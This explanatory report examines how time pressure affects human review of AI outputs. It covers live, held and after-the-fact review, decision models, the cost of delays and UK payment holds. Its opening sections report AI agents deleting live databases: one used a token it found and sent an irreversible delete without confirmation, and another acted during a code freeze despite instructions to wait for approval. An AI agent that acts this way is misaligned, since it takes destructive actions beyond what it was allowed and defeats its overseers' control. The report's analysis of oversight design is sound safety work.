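# Time pressure in human oversight of AI: synchronous and asynchronous review

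## What synchronous and asynchronous review are

Human oversight of AI means that people check what an AI system produces or does and can reject it, change it or stop it. The time they have to do this varies widely. A safety driver in a self-driving car may have a second to brake, while a doctor can reread an AI-drafted report over lunch before signing it. Review is synchronous when the system sets the pace and asynchronous when the person doing the checking (the reviewer) sets it. People use these terms in different ways, and they often confuse how long the reviewer has with whether the review comes before the system's output takes effect.

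### One deletion, three arrangements

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live customer database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running code or using websites. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the agent was doing a routine job and deleted the database in nine seconds without asking for confirmation (Euronews, 2026). Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, which hosted the database, explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to send one delete command to Railway's programming interface. The interface ran such commands at once, with no way to undo them, although the same deletion made through Railway's website could have been undone for 48 hours. Railway later recovered the data.

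Suppose that an engineer has the job of reviewing that command, and that the company can choose how.

In the first arrangement, the engineer watches the agent's work live and can press a stop button. The engineer has at most nine seconds, and can use only the time left after the delete command appears on the screen. The engineer can save the whole database only by recognising the command, realising that it targets live data and pressing the button before the agent sends it. This is close to what happened. According to the accountancy body ICAEW, Crane was watching the agent at the time and had no means of preventing the loss.

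In the second arrangement, the deletion waits until the engineer approves it. The engineer can take ten minutes or a day to look up which database the string of characters in the command refers to, check that a backup exists, and find out why the agent is trying to delete the data. The database stays intact during the review, so rejecting the deletion prevents the loss, but waiting for a decision delays whatever depends on the agent's work. Railway's own assistant already works this way. Abdelwahab explains that it stages every destructive operation for the user to review first.

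In the third, the agent works overnight and the engineer reads its log the next morning. The engineer has all day to work out what happened, and can revoke the token, tighten the agent's permissions and restore a backup if there is one, but can no longer prevent the deletion. How much the engineer can repair depends on how reversible the action was. Since the incident, Railway has changed its programming interface so that deleted data stays recoverable for 48 hours. Under that rule, an engineer who opened the log at nine in the morning could still recover everything.

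The engineer at the live screen is doing synchronous review. The other two arrangements are asynchronous. In held review, the output or action waits until the reviewer decides, while in after-the-fact review it has already taken effect by the time the reviewer sees it.

An action is held for review only if the system cannot take it without approval. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a code freeze (a period when the software is not supposed to be changed), despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. An agent told to wait can still act, so unless something outside the agent blocks the command, a person who believes they are doing held review is doing one of the other two kinds, and may find out only from the log.

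### How long, and before or after

Deliberation time is the time a reviewer spends on one case before deciding. A review can be hurried or leisurely whether it happens before or after the effect, and a hold does not guarantee careful thought.

The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, describes a counterexample. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's automated Robodebt scheme matched tax records against welfare recipients' reported income and issued debt notices where the figures differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review because internal targets rewarded volume. The check was meant to happen before the notices took effect, yet it involved almost no time for deliberation. Social media moderators also have little time. After software flags a post,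 a moderator has seconds to judge whether it is harmful, and that time is the same whether the post is hidden or public in the meantime.

Time pressure is any time limit, visible timer, quota or deadline that makes reviewers decide sooner than they otherwise would. Live review often involves it because the system will not wait, but a manager can impose it on any arrangement. The time reviewers need also depends on the judgment they are making. The EDPS points out that confirming that a picture shows a person driving takes less time than deciding whether it shows a driving offence.

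### Gates and switches

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two oversight roles by what happens if the person does nothing, rather than by speed. In some systems, the process cannot produce its output without the person's contribution, so the person works as a gate. Baum and Laux reserve the phrase "human in the loop" for this case. In other systems, the process produces its output by default, and the person can only prevent, change or override it. That person is a switch, or a "human on the loop".

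The difference is easy to miss on the usual scales of automation. On an older scale by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, a computer at level five carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between these adjacent levels, because an approval requirement is a gate and a veto window is a switch. The change matters when a reviewer is short of time. If the engineer in the database example gets a phone call and never returns to the request, the deletion waits if it needs approval but goes ahead if there is only a veto window.

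Baum and Laux then divide the switches by timing. A synchronous overseer monitors the system in real time and can intervene at once. An asynchronous overseer reviews daily logs or weekly audits, too late to change the individual decisions in them, and corrects how the system will behave in future. An anticipatory overseer sets limits before the system acts and revises them based on how it behaves. Their example is emergency braking in an autonomous car, which happens too fast for anyone to correct, although a person can adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand. The choice of token in the PocketOS case was also a matter of anticipatory oversight. The agent's token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project. Choosing a token determines which actions will need review, but it differs from review because nobody is examining an output.

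Baum and Laux call held review, where a batch of decisions goes out only after someone has looked through it, "synchronous with latency". The label applies however long the review takes, because the person can still change the decisions. If release strictly requires a sign-off, their definitions also make the person a gate, so the label fits best where the batch would otherwise go out by default. Other authors use "real-time" in much the same way. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report on a patient, which need not be quick. It contrasts real-time oversight with systemic oversight, in which, for instance, a developer follows a system's performance over many cases and eventually retrains it.

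This usage is right for questions of prevention and responsibility. A lawyer who asks whether anybody could have stopped a particular decision will want to group live review with held review and separate both from the morning log. The EDPS makes the same distinction, and treats the period before an output takes effect as the critical window for protecting people's rights.

For a question about human accuracy, review should be divided by how much time the reviewer has, not by whether the decision comes before the action takes effect. An engineer with a held request works in nearly the same conditions as one reading a log, because both can reread, look things up, ask a colleague and come back after a break. An engineer at a live screen can do none of this. We can learn little about people who had an afternoon from a finding about people who had eight seconds, even if both groups decided before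 anything took effect. In this report, "asynchronous" therefore covers both held and after-the-fact review, but the two keep separate names because only held review can prevent the harm outright.

Veto windows are hard to classify. They are synchronous because the clock runs whether or not the reviewer has finished, and that description clearly fits a ten-second window. But Railway's 48 hours are in effect a very long veto window on the permanent loss of data, and a reviewer can work within them much as in held review if somebody notices the deletion in time.

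### Misses, false alarms and overreliance

A reviewer can go wrong in two directions. A miss is a flawed output that the reviewer approves. A false alarm is a sound output that the reviewer rejects. (Some papers call a miss a "false positive", on the view that approval is the positive result.) Imagine a reviewer who checks 100 outputs, of which 20 are flawed:

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
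| Flawed outputs | 6 (misses) | 14 | 20 |
| Sound outputs | 72 | 8 (false alarms) | 80 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The reviewer is right 86 times out of 100. They miss 6 of the 20 flawed outputs, a miss rate of 30%, and reject 8 of the 80 sound ones, a false alarm rate of 10%. Suppose the same reviewer has to hurry and leans towards approval, so that they miss 12 of the flawed outputs and reject only 4 of the sound ones. Misses have doubled, but overall accuracy has fallen only from 86% to 84%, so a study that reported accuracy alone would make the hurry look almost harmless. Someone who approved everything without reading it would still be right 80% of the time.

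Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a problem of signal detection, a framework psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. It distinguishes between how well a reviewer can tell flawed outputs from sound ones and how readily the reviewer rejects outputs in general. Time pressure might affect either, and the remedies would differ.

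Overreliance is a related idea from research on how people make decisions with AI advice. It means agreeing with a recommendation that is wrong or not the best available. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a similar definition and pairs it with under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice. If the 100 outputs in the table were recommendations and approval meant following them, all 6 misses would count as overreliance.

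It is harder to establish whether the AI caused those 6 mistakes. Perhaps the reviewer would have answered correctly alone in 4 cases but switched after seeing the recommendation, and would have made the other 2 mistakes anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance cannot be inferred when a person's first answer already matched the advice, because the person may just have agreed with it. Experiments can distinguish these cases by asking for the person's answer before showing the AI's. Records of ordinary work usually contain only the final decision, so they can show mistakes but rarely how many the AI caused.

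### What a reviewer needs besides time

Time helps an overseer only if they can use it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs causal power, meaning a real ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. They need epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and how to avert it. They need self-control, which includes the ability to stay attentive through a dull shift. They also need fitting intentions, which means they must want to reduce the risk. The paper treats competence as supporting these conditions rather than as a fifth, since a specialist is more likely to understand the situation and use their powers well.

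Too little time can undermine these conditions directly. Sterz and colleagues note that a person with a few seconds to respond to a warning may never understand the situation, and that an override available for only a split second gives them hardly any power. But the conditions can also fail when there is plenty of time. If the held deletion request shows only a database's identifier, the engineer could study it all day without learning whether customers depend on the database. According to Gaube and colleagues, the relevant cue has to be available, and the person then has to notice it and interpret it correctly. More time helps mainly with noticing and interpreting.

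European law addresses many of the same points. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months in most cases, which gives reviewers a record to examine afterwards. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), overseers are expected under Article 14 to understand a system's limits, to stay aware of their own tendency to overtrust it, and to be able to override or halt it. Article 26 does not explicitly list time among the things overseers need, though "support" could be read to include it.

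Authority and motivation are probably the easiest conditions to overlook, since an organisation chart will show a reviewer whether or not the reviewer has them. Baum and Laux observe that a person who must click "approve" on every decision, but does so without judgment, is a gate but provides no oversight. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Poland sorted job seekers into three categories of support, and employment advisers could in principle override it. The EDPS describes heavy workloads, poor training and unclear guidelines, and adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Lighter workloads would have given advisers more time per case, but those whose managers prohibited overrides still could not have acted on their doubts.

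## How accuracy should change with time: models of judgment

How much should extra time improve a reviewer's accuracy in deciding whether to reject an AI system's output? Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this question since the late nineteenth century, using tasks in which people choose between two answers. People tend to make more mistakes when they decide faster, which is known as the speed-accuracy tradeoff. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) describes the pattern as nearly universal, from insects to rodents to primates. The standard mathematical account is the drift-diffusion model, which also predicts cases where extra time does not help or does harm.

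### Evidence and boundaries

The model treats a decision as a running total of evidence, which Krajbich (2026), in *The Drift Diffusion Model*, likens to a tug-of-war. As a reviewer reads an AI-written report, each relevant thing they notice moves the total a little towards approval or rejection. When the total reaches the boundary for either verdict, the reviewer stops and gives that verdict. Because the evidence is noisy, the total sometimes reaches the wrong boundary even when the evidence as a whole favours the right one.

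Three numbers govern the process. The drift, v, is the average rate at which evidence moves the total towards the correct verdict. It depends on how hard the case is and on how able the reviewer is. The boundaries lie at a distance a on either side of the starting point, so a larger a means that the reviewer wants more evidence before committing. The noise, s, is the amount by which the evidence fluctuates from moment to moment. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give formulas for accuracy and for average decision time:

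P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

Mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(va/s²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows from 0, and the units of time are arbitrary. With a drift of 0.5, noise of 1 and boundaries at a distance of 1, the reviewer is right 1/(1 + 0.368) of the time, or 73%, and takes 2 × tanh(0.5) = 0.92 units on average. Moving the boundaries to 2 raises accuracy to 88% and the average time to 4 × tanh(1) = 3.05 units, so the reviewer takes about 3.3 times as long to gain 15 percentage points. Moving them to 3 takes another 2.4 units and gains only 7 more points.

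Since the returns diminish, someone with a queue of cases should stop well short of certainty. Bogacz and colleagues prove that a single best boundary exists for someone who wants the most correct answers per unit of time, and for someone who gives accuracy extra weight. They also show that if the evidence behaves as the model assumes, no other procedure reaches a given accuracy in less time on average.

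### Stopping when ready and stopping on cue

These formulas apply to a person who stops when ready, which researchers call free response. In the alternative, called interrogation, the person must answer at a set moment and gives whichever verdict the total favours by then. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) applies the model to the human operators in such teams, and describes free response as operators taking their own time and interrogation as working under time pressure. This contrast resembles the one between asynchronous and synchronous review.

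When a reviewer must answer at a set time T (interrogation), accuracy is Φ(v√T/s), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. With the same drift and noise as before, a reviewer who must answer after exactly 3.05 units is right 81% of the time, compared with 88% for the reviewer who chose when to stop and took 3.05 units on average.

The extra seven points come from spending the time unevenly. In some cases the evidence happens to be clear early and the reviewer can stop, while in others it stays balanced for a long time. A fixed slot wastes time on the clear cases and cuts off the balanced ones. If the model is roughly right, a reviewer with 20 outputs and 100 minutes should do better by dividing the time freely than by working to a timer that moves on every five minutes. Many real deadlines fall between the two, because they let the reviewer answer early but not late.

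### Helpful, absent and misleading evidence

All of this assumed that the evidence points the right way on balance. The same formulas give very different results when it doesn't:

| Distance to boundary | Helpful evidence (v = 0.5) | No useful evidence (v = 0) | Misleading evidence (v = −0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% correct, time 0.92 | 50% correct, time 1.00 | 38% correct, time 0.98 |
| 2 | 88% correct, time 3.05 | 50% correct, time 4.00 | 27% correct, time 3.70 |
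| 3 | 95% correct, time 5.43 | 50% correct, time 9.00 | 18% correct, time 7.62 |

Drift is zero when nothing the reviewer can see helps them decide. This is true for the engineer whose deletion request shows only a database's identifier, and for a reviewer who can see the whole of a proof but doesn't know the mathematics. Such a reviewer will do no better than a coin toss, even with four times as long. Noise alone will eventually carry the total to a boundary, so they may feel that they have considered the matter and reached a judgment.

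Drift is negative when the evidence presented favours the wrong verdict. An AI-written report might describe nine tests that passed and omit the one that failed, or a model trained to convince people might have produced a fluent argument for a false answer. Careful readers then do worse than hasty ones because they collect more of the misleading evidence. Nobody can detect the problem from the reviewer's pace, since a drift of −0.25 produces the same average decision time as a drift of 0.25. Evidence from another source would help, such as running the omitted test.

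A real caseload probably mixes all three. Suppose the drift is 0.5 in 70% of cases, zero in 20% and −0.25 in the remaining 10%. Overall accuracy is 65% with the boundaries at 1 and 74% with them at 2, but it levels off at about 80% as they move further out. In laboratory experiments, people's accuracy also levels off as they get more time to answer. Ratcliff and Rouder (1998), in *Modeling Response Times for Two-Choice Decisions*, give this as one reason the model needed a drift that varies from trial to trial.

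Variation in drift also makes records of ordinary work easy to misread. In an example from Ratcliff and Rouder, people get 95% of easy cases right and take 400 milliseconds on average, and they get 80% of hard cases right and take 600 milliseconds. If an analyst pools the two, the average wrong answer takes 560 milliseconds and the average right answer 491. The hard cases caused both the delay and the errors, but the pooled averages make it look as though taking longer leads to mistakes. An experimenter can avoid this misreading by setting the time limit instead of letting people choose how long to take.

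### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which Langer and colleagues apply to both inaccurate and unfair AI outputs, assumes that every output arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Flawed outputs arouse more suspicion than sound ones on average, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the level of suspicion above which the reviewer rejects an output, measured here from the average for sound outputs.

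In the earlier example of 100 outputs, the reviewer's 6 misses and 8 false alarms correspond to a sensitivity of 1.8 and a criterion of 1.3. Hurrying doubled the misses to 12, which could happen in several ways:

| | Sensitivity | Criterion | Misses (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 1.8 | 1.3 | 6 | 8 |
| Hurried, criterion rises | 1.8 | 2.1 | 12 | about 2 |
| Hurried, sensitivity falls | 1.0 | 1.3 | 12 | 8 |
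| Hurried, both change | 1.4 | 1.6 | 12 | 4 |

The hurried reviewer in the original example raised 4 false alarms, so both had changed. Counting the misses alone could not have shown this.

If only the criterion has risen, a manager can undo the change by telling the reviewer to reject more readily. If sensitivity has fallen to 1.0, the same instruction can bring misses back to 6, but the reviewer will then reject about 25 sound outputs instead of 8. The reviewer needs more time or better evidence to regain the lost sensitivity.

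The drift-diffusion model suggests how hurry could produce each pattern. With closer boundaries, the reviewer decides on less evidence and makes both kinds of error more often. The reviewer may also lean towards one verdict, either because the total of the evidence starts nearer to that boundary or because the reviewer shifts the point at which evidence counts as neutral (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008, *The Diffusion Decision Model*). This shift is the exact counterpart of moving the criterion.

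A head start for one verdict matters more when the boundaries are close. If the total starts at x₀, measured towards the correct verdict, accuracy becomes (1 − exp(−2v(a + x₀)/s²)) / (1 − exp(−4va/s²)). Suppose a reviewer starts half a unit nearer to "approve", with a drift of 0.5 and noise of 1. With the boundaries at 2, they miss 21% of flawed outputs and reject about 6% of sound ones. With the boundaries at 1, they miss 54% and reject 10%. The reviewer's initial trust in the system is the same in both cases, but when hurried they gather less evidence that could overcome it.

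Researchers disagree about what time pressure changes. In some blocks of trials, Ratcliff and Rouder told people to judge the brightness of a patch as fast as possible, and showed a "too slow" message after any answer over 550 milliseconds. They modelled the effect as closer boundaries with the drift unchanged. But Boag, Innes and colleagues (2025), in *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence-Accumulation Modeling*, point to a 2014 experiment in which time pressure also lowered the drift, a result that several later studies replicated. *Vision for the blind* describes such findings as awkward for the theory, because the model does not naturally explain why requiring less evidence before answering should make the evidence worse.

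The effect of time pressure may depend on practice. In *Dissociable mechanisms of speed-accuracy tradeoff during visual perceptual learning*, people judged which way a field of dots was moving. Stressing accuracy over speed widened their boundaries throughout training, but raised their drift only at the beginning. If this carries over to review, hurrying should narrow everyone's boundaries but also lower novices' drift. With the boundaries cut from 2 to 1, an expert whose drift stayed at 0.5 would fall from 88% accuracy to 73%, while a novice whose drift also fell from 0.5 to 0.35 would end up at 67%.

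### From one second to an afternoon

The model may not apply to someone checking a contract or a code change. Ratcliff and McKoon say it suits only single-stage decisions that take less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds on average, and they give reasoning tasks as an example of what it may not fit.

The time limit may be stricter than necessary. Psychologists have since tried the model on a task in which each decision took several seconds, and changes in difficulty, instructions and payoffs affected its parameters much as they do in faster tasks. The assumption that a decision has a single stage is harder to drop. Ratcliff and Rouder suggest that much longer decisions probably consist of several attempts, in which the person fails to decide, or decides with too little confidence, and tries again with different information or a different standard.

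That sounds a lot like careful review. The engineer looks at the identifier, learns nothing useful from it, searches for the database it refers to and looks at the request again. In the model's terms, the drift is zero until the search succeeds and perhaps 0.5 afterwards. Accuracy then rises in jumps instead of along a smooth curve. The engineer's accuracy is 50% if time runs out just before the search finishes, and might be 73% if it runs out soon after. If so, what matters about a deadline is which checks a reviewer can complete before it.

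Boag and colleagues explain that the standard models also assume that evidence arrives at a steady average rate and that the person's boundaries stay fixed during a decision. Researchers have built versions that relax both assumptions, which require much more computation. In some, the boundaries close in over time, so the person decides on less and less evidence. Krajbich lists this as still debated, along with the possibility that evidence leaks away as people accumulate it.

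Leakage would matter a lot in a long review, where a reviewer may have forgotten page 3 by page 40. In a version of the model that Bogacz and colleagues analyse, the running total of evidence decays at a constant rate, so recent evidence counts for more than early evidence. With a drift of 0.5, noise of 1 and a decay rate of 0.5, a reviewer who must answer on cue cannot exceed 84% accuracy, however late the cue comes. Without the leak, the same reviewer would reach 98% after 16 units of time. Taking notes should therefore help more as a review gets longer.

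Reviewers also choose what to look at, whereas participants in the classic experiments watch whatever the experimenter puts on the screen. Krajbich notes that drift can depend on several features of the options, with weights that change as attention shifts, and that some models incorporate people's eye movements. These models only partly account for reviewers' choices, because glancing between two things already in view is a much smaller choice than deciding whether to open a log file or call a colleague. A reviewer who opens the wrong file may spend an hour gathering no useful evidence, so drift stays at zero.

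Reviewers also get tired and bored. Boag and colleagues report that fatigue and inattention can lower the drift over a session, while impatience can lead people to accept less evidence so that they finish sooner. Both can reduce accuracy by the same amount, so distinguishing them also requires decision times. The reviewer with a drift of 0.5 and boundaries at 2 is right 88% of the time and needs an average of 3.05 units per case. If fatigue halves the drift, accuracy falls to 73% and the average time rises to 3.70. If impatience halves the boundaries, accuracy also falls to 73%, but the average time drops to 0.92. The impatient reviewer could get back to 88% by slowing down to the old pace. The tired one would need about 12 units per case, and would probably do better to stop and come back the next day.

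Researchers have begun to test how well the approach works outside the laboratory. Boag, Strickland and colleagues, in *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild*, survey its use in air traffic control, driving, maritime surveillance and the reading of forensic and medical images. *Knowing When to Move* (2026) covers traffic decisions, where the information keeps changing while people decide, and draws on models of pedestrians crossing roads and drivers taking over from automated vehicles. Events set the pace in most of these tasks, so the models have better support for synchronous review than for asynchronous review, where a request is held and an engineer has time to consider it.

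## What delay costs and what it prevents

Holding an action for slow review lets the reviewer catch more mistakes, but everything that depends on the action has to wait. A short calculation can show when the hold is worth it.

### When a hold pays for itself

Let p be the chance that an action is flawed, and L the loss if a flawed action goes through. Let m_fast and m_slow be the miss rates of a quick and a slow review. Quick review lets through an average loss of p·L·m_fast per action, and slow review lets through p·L·m_slow. Holding the action pays when

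p · L · (m_fast − m_slow) > cost of delay + cost of extra reviewer time

Suppose that 1% of an agent's actions are flawed and that each flawed action that gets through costs $50,000. A quick look misses 60% of them and a slow review misses 30%. The slow review then saves an average of 0.01 × $50,000 × 0.3 = $150 per action, so a four-hour hold is worthwhile if the delay and extra labour together cost less than $150. If the slow review takes an extra half-hour from an engineer who costs $100 an hour, the labour costs $50. The delay must then cost less than $100, or $25 an hour.

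The gap between the two miss rates depends on what the reviewer can find out during the hold. With no useful evidence, the gap is zero. With misleading evidence, it is negative, so the hold does harm even if the delay itself has no downside.

The formula also leaves out false alarms. If slow review cuts them from 10% to 5% of sound actions, and each false alarm wastes $200 of work, the hold saves another $9.90 per action. But a reviewer with more time might find more reasons for doubt and reject more sound work. With 99 sound actions for every flawed one, a small change in the false alarm rate can matter a lot if rejections are expensive.

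Even when holding every action pays, holding only the riskier ones may pay more. Suppose each hold costs $100 in delay and labour, and a company would save a net $500,000 by holding all of its agent's next 10,000 actions instead of giving them all a quick look. Suppose also that software flags 400 of those actions, including half of the 100 flawed ones. A flagged action has a 12.5% chance of being flawed, so holding it saves $1,875 on average, before the cost of the hold. Holding an unflagged action saves only about $78, which is less than the hold costs. Holding only the flagged actions would therefore save the company a net $710,000.

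### Reversibility and the speed of harm

After-the-fact review can give the reviewer just as much time without making anyone wait, but a flawed action does harm before the reviewer catches it. Part of that harm is an irreversible loss, U. The rest builds up at a rate of h per hour for the t hours until detection.

Suppose that held and after-the-fact review take the same reviewer time and have the same miss rate, m, and that a missed flaw costs the same under both. Holding then pays when

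p · (1 − m) · (U + h·t) > cost of delay

In these invented examples, p is 1%, m is 30%, and the after-the-fact reviewer reads the log 15 hours later:

| Flawed action | Loss nobody can undo | Harm per hour until detection | Most that a hold is worth, per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emailing customer records to a stranger | $50,000 | $0 | $350 |
| Publishing a wrong price | $0 | $2,000 | $210 |
| Deleting a database that has a 48-hour undo | $0 | $200 | $21 |
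| Misfiling internal documents | $100 | $0 | $0.70 |

If the delay costs $30, the company should hold the emails and the price changes and check the rest the next day. Alternatively, a reviewer could check new prices within an hour of the change, which would limit the harm to $2,000 and make a hold worth only $14. Checking sooner doesn't help with emails, because the harm is done once they arrive.

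Live review makes most sense when waiting would cause harm, as with a car that needs to brake, or when harm builds slowly enough for a person to interrupt it. The nine-second database deletion was too fast for a person to interrupt, and waiting would not have caused harm.

Payment scams show how large the irreversible part can be. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a fraudster tricks someone into sending money. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) reports that victims' banks in the UK recovered only 16% of the value of claims that qualified for reimbursement. It also cites evidence that victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them. Romance scam victims make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise what has happened, according to UK Finance, the banking industry's trade association. Stopping an early payment could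 prevent several later ones.

Reversibility is partly a design choice. When Railway extended its 48-hour undo to commands sent through its programming interface, it made a hold on deletions much less valuable. But as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents*, a rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, which may not exist once an agent has taken consequential and irreversible actions. If an agent deletes a database and then emails every customer that their account is closed, restoring the database won't unsend the emails.

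### When cases queue

How much a delay matters also depends on how many other cases are waiting. In the simplest textbook queue, cases arrive at random, and one reviewer handles them in reviews that vary randomly in length. If the reviewer can handle μ cases an hour and λ arrive, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision is 1/(μ − λ) hours.

If a reviewer can handle 10 cases an hour and 8 arrive, the average case takes half an hour, including the wait. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, it takes two hours. The average time quadruples even though the workload has grown by less than a fifth and each review still takes six minutes. At 10 or more arrivals an hour, the backlog grows without limit.

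Every extra case also delays the cases behind it. At 8 arrivals an hour, one more case adds 2.5 hours to the combined time that all cases spend in the queue. At 9.5 arrivals, it adds 40 hours. If each of those hours costs $10, sending one more action to the busy reviewer costs $400, more than the $150 that the slow review saves. Whether holding an action saves money therefore depends on the length of the queue as well as on the action itself.

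A backlog also puts pressure on the reviewer to hurry. To get the average back down to half an hour with 9.5 arrivals an hour, the reviewer has to handle 11.5 cases an hour, cutting the average review from 6 minutes to 5.2. If the company adds more agents and arrivals reach 16 an hour, keeping that half-hour average leaves only 3.3 minutes per case. The reviewer is rushed even though nobody has set a time limit and the process still looks like held review. If hurrying raises the miss rate from 30% to 45%, slow review saves only $75 per action. If the miss rate reaches 60%, slow review still causes delay but gives no more protection than a quick look.

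Spare capacity greatly reduces delay. With 9.5 arrivals an hour, a second reviewer working from the same queue would cut the average time from two hours to about eight minutes. Each reviewer would be idle a little over half the time, which may be hard to justify to a manager who measures how busy reviewers are.

### A deliberate hold on payments

UK law allows banks to hold suspicious payments for a few days. *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017) normally require a payment to reach the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) added an exception that took effect on 30 October 2024 and was still in force in August 2026. The exception covers sterling payments within the UK, except those initiated by or through the recipient.

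A bank can use the exception if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day. It may then delay the payment only to contact the payer or a relevant third party, such as the police, and work out whether to go ahead. The delay can last no longer than this requires, and must end by the close of the fourth business day after the bank received the order.

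By the end of the next business day, the bank must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything the bank needs from them, unless telling them would be unlawful. It must also cover any charges and interest the delay causes, even if it later refuses the payment.

These conditions largely fit the decision model. Requiring grounds for suspicion restricts holds to payments with a high p. The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from the UK's financial regulator, adds that an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious and that banks need an objective factual basis. Under the guidance, banks should also release a payment as soon as they establish that they should make it, instead of routinely waiting until the fourth day. Making banks pay charges and interest gives them a reason to keep delays short, but the FCA interprets this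 duty narrowly, so a customer who misses an investment opportunity because of a hold gets no compensation for it.

The extra days give the bank time to bring in other people. UK Finance describes one case in an undated paper that argued for longer holds before the law changed. A customer insisted on paying into an investment, even after a police officer had visited and become confident it was a scam. His wife asked the officer to return the next day, when their son would be there. After the second visit, the customer recognised the risk and thanked his bank.

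Most cases need much less time. The same paper reports that at a bank already holding some payments past the next-day limit, 92% of confirmed scams were resolved on the same day and about 5% after the limit. But the slow cases can be expensive. UK Finance expected investment and romance scams to need the longest holds, and in 2021 investment scams made up 6% of APP scams by number but 22% by value.

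Another bank cancelled any payment still unresolved at the next-day limit, which happened with 38% of its alerts. Customers resubmitted the payment in 8% of all alerts, and in the other 30% the bank never learned whether the customer had given up or had paid through someone else. A hold can therefore appear to have prevented a loss that happened elsewhere.

The government estimated the net benefit of the hold at £87.7 million, according to *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), an opinion from the RPC, the committee that checks such estimates. Nearly all of this was money that banks would no longer have to pay back to victims. The government put almost no figure on what using the hold would cost banks, partly because they would presumably use it only when it was worth it to them. Because of a spreadsheet error, an earlier version of the estimate put the number of payments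 that trigger fraud alerts at 16 to 27 million instead of 2.7 to 16.4 million. Correcting this accounts for most of the fall in the expected annual benefit to business, from £33.1 million to £9.3 million.

The hold's effect is harder to judge. The monthly value of APP scams was about 21% lower after October 2024 than in 2023, but banks also had to start reimbursing most victims that month. Frontier Economics considers the reimbursement rule a key driver of the fall, but its evaluation did not cover the law on delayed payments. Frontier found limited evidence that tighter fraud controls in general had caused material wider harm to consumers or businesses.

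### Choosing which of an agent's actions to hold

After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society recommended similar selectiveness for AI agents in an international consensus. They accept that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and want them to decide at defined points based on the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, with monitoring and batch review among the other tools. Singapore's own guidelines for agents list four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and user-set limits.

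Defeating the purpose of a fast agent is a strong objection to holding every action for approval. Gardhouse and colleagues note that even effective oversight can make agents much more costly to deploy and undermine their main selling point, their ability to work on their own. An agent that takes 200 actions to finish a task and waits half an hour for approval of each spends 100 hours waiting. If only two of the actions need approval, it waits for one hour, or less if it can work on other parts of the task in the meantime.

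Selective holds work only if someone can tell in advance which actions are dangerous, and an action's name may not be enough to tell. In the PocketOS case, the same deletion was reversible through Railway's website and irreversible through its programming interface. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that people have to specify the triggers for an emergency shutdown beforehand, although an agent may meet situations that nobody anticipated. The triggers for a hold have the same problem. A company can partly address it by holding any action it cannot classify, but this adds delay whenever the agent does something new.

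The Singapore contributors also want approval requirements to relax as an agent proves reliable. In the model, a good record is evidence that p is low, but it takes a long record to show that p is very low. If reviewers have carefully checked 300 similar actions and found no flaws, they can be about 95% confident that p is below 1%. They need about 3,000 such checks to be equally confident that p is below 0.1%. A record of 3,000 may be enough to stop holding actions that could lose $50,000, since at a p of 0.1% slow review saves at most $15 on each. If a flawed action could lose $5 million, slow review could still save up to $1,500 per action, so the hold is probably worth keeping.

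## Experiments on judgment under time limits, without AI

The value of a hold depends on how many more flaws a slow reviewer catches than a fast one, and the calculations above assumed figures for both. Psychologists have measured the difference by varying how long people get while keeping the rest of the task the same. The participants in these experiments had no AI adviser, although AI made some of the material they judged.

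### True and false headlines

Judging whether a news headline is true is a simple form of review, in which accepting a false headline is a miss and rejecting a true one is a false alarm. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, showed 32 headlines, half of them false, to 760 American Republicans and Democrats. Participants earned five pence for each headline they judged correctly. About half the participants had no time limit. The others saw a countdown on the screen and had to answer within six seconds or lose the payment for that headline.

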